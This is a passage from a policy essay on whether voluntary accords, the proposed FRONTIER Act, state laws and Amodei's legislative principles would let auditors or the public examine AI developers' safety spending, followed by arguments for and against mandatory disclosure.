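The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It calls for internal teams, outside assessors and board committees, all of which could examine safety budgets if the companies let them. It has some value, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements with outside evaluators. Amodei also welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger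 the public.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make checks compulsory, but the House has not passed the bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two committees. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

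The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Development spending includes security and evaluation, so a company near a threshold would have to add up part of its safety budget, but it wouldn't have to report that part separately.

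Every large developer would need a yearly third-party audit of whether it had followed its published framework. The auditor could see all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the job. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. But the developer would choose the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

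The auditor would also have to assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. This requirement is probably the bill's best basis for examining a safety budget. A head of safety isn't really empowered if a product manager can take away their chips, so an auditor could reasonably ask for records of refused requests before reaching a conclusion. But the bill doesn't define empowerment, so a less thorough auditor could check only the job title.

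The company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It isn't clear how much of the report the government would see. One provision sends federal officials the redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the Under Secretary received only the redacted version, a company might be able to hide a criticism of its safety budget by calling the figures a trade secret.

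Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their framework, governance and protections were adequate and whether they followed them. The judgment of adequacy matters for budgets because a verifier could report that a safety team was too small even if the company had fully followed its framework.

The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. If a model the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, the government could revoke the verifier's licence. The verifier could keep its licence if it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier worried about an understaffed monitoring team would therefore have good reason to say so in writing. This would offset some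 of the pressure to please the client, because staying silent might put the verifier out of business.

Violations of the audit and verification rules could cost up to $1 million a day. A 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes emergency orders that would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day and, if deliberate, lead to criminal charges. A small safety budget would justify such an order only if it had left the company with a model that posed this kind of risk.

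The most contentious part of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the provision is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That is a fair concern, since writing the same report in a different format for each state would take a safety team's time away from more useful work.

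The federal bill could seriously limit regulation of safety budgets, because it contains no rule on how much developers spend and would probably prevent California or New York from adding one. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A narrower rule could serve both sides by requiring states to accept the federal audit report but letting them request information it doesn't contain.

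OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support makes some form of audit requirement more likely to pass, but whether auditors would examine spending depends on the details of the requirement.

### Amodei's outline of 30 November

The five principles for legislation that Amodei outlines in an essay also leave out safety budgets. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a new model or use it internally, public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and regulators to be able to block dangerous ones. He also proposes embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor, and limits on models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities.

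The limits on capability could still affect budgets more than a spending rule would. Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models that cross set thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's original scaling policy created an incentive to fund safeguards by promising to pause, and such a law would restore that incentive and extend it to competitors. This depends on someone outside the company deciding what counts as a matching improvement, because executives could otherwise declare last year's safeguards good enough.

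Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

The new Congress may be friendlier to such laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill that all of them supported would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 more votes in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting AI staff who report dangers. A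 short disclosure rule might also have a better chance than a full system of licensed verifiers.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Could they examine a safety budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, agreed in May 2024 | Nobody with a formal role | The companies promise "sufficient resources", but no auditor has a right to see them |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the AI Act behind it | AI Office, boards, and internal or outside auditors | Yes, under the commitment on resources |
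| California's SB 53 | In force | State attorney general | Only if the company's framework includes a promise about resources |
| California's SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Private certifying bodies | Perhaps, if the certifier asked |
| California's AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | A public register of auditors | It concerns auditors' conduct, not budgets |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State oversight office and attorney general | Much as under SB 53 |
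| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditors | Probably, where spending affects compliance |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal team, outside assessor and board committee | If the company lets them |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Yearly auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes, where the records are necessary for their work |
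| Amodei's principles | Outline for legislation | Public agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Perhaps, but he proposes no rule on spending |

### Whether developers should have to publish safety spending

None of these measures would give the public regular figures on each developer's safety spending. A law could require them, though the benefits would depend largely on the law's details.

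The first argument for disclosure is that it would let readers compare safety spending. OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, and neither company has much reason to adopt the other's definition. A regulator could apply one definition to every developer. Even if the definition were poor, using it consistently would let readers see when a company's spending fell or when one developer spent a quarter of what its rivals did, neither of which they can see today.

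Regular reporting would also make it harder for a developer to abandon a promise quietly. A yearly report on OpenAI's 20% compute pledge would have come too late for the Superalignment team, which lasted about ten months. If the team's reported share of 1% to 2% is right, quarterly reports would have shown by the end of 2023 that it was getting far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Senators could then have asked about a specific number while the team still existed.

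The most serious practical objection is that a company can relabel work without lying. The law could punish false statements, as the FRONTIER Act would for those in the reports that accompany new models, but that wouldn't prevent relabelling. Auditors could catch crude cases, especially sudden ones. If reported alignment spending doubled in a quarter while the alignment team and its chip-hours stayed the same, someone would have to explain the difference. Gradual relabelling is harder to detect.

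Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some spending figures secret. A rival that saw spending on interpretability triple might guess that the company had made a discovery. Security spending is more sensitive, because a hacker could use the figures to find the developer that spends least on guarding its model weights. A company could probably manage both risks by sending the full table to the regulator and publishing only broad percentages six months later, with security left out. The EU code already works roughly this way, since the AI Office sees more than the public does.

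Disclosure could also lead developers to treat a typical figure as a ceiling. Suppose three developers of equal size spend 2%, 6% and 13% of their compute on safety. After they publish these figures, the first raises its share to 5% out of embarrassment, while the third cuts its share to 8% after investors ask why it spends so much more than its rivals. The lowest share has more than doubled, but total spending on safety has fallen by about a tenth.

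Whether this would be a good trade depends on what safety spending does. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, as Amodei argues, raising the lowest share from 2% to 5% could be worth the loss. But the developer that spent 13% might have been producing alignment research that everyone could use, and the other two might not replace it. A legal minimum makes this problem worse, because a company that meets it can tell critics it has done what the law requires.

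These objections are much stronger against a single public percentage than against a report of planned and actual resources. Such a report is harder to distort by relabelling and wouldn't create an obvious industry average for companies to settle at. It would also need to include the teams' original requests, in case the company had planned too little from the start.

Such a report would take little work for a developer that already tracks its compute and staff. Regulators would have a harder job, because they would have to read the reports and know enough to ask why a request had failed. In September, Amodei argued that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI could start publishing planned and actual resources next quarter without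 waiting for Congress, which would give lawmakers real examples on which to base a rule.
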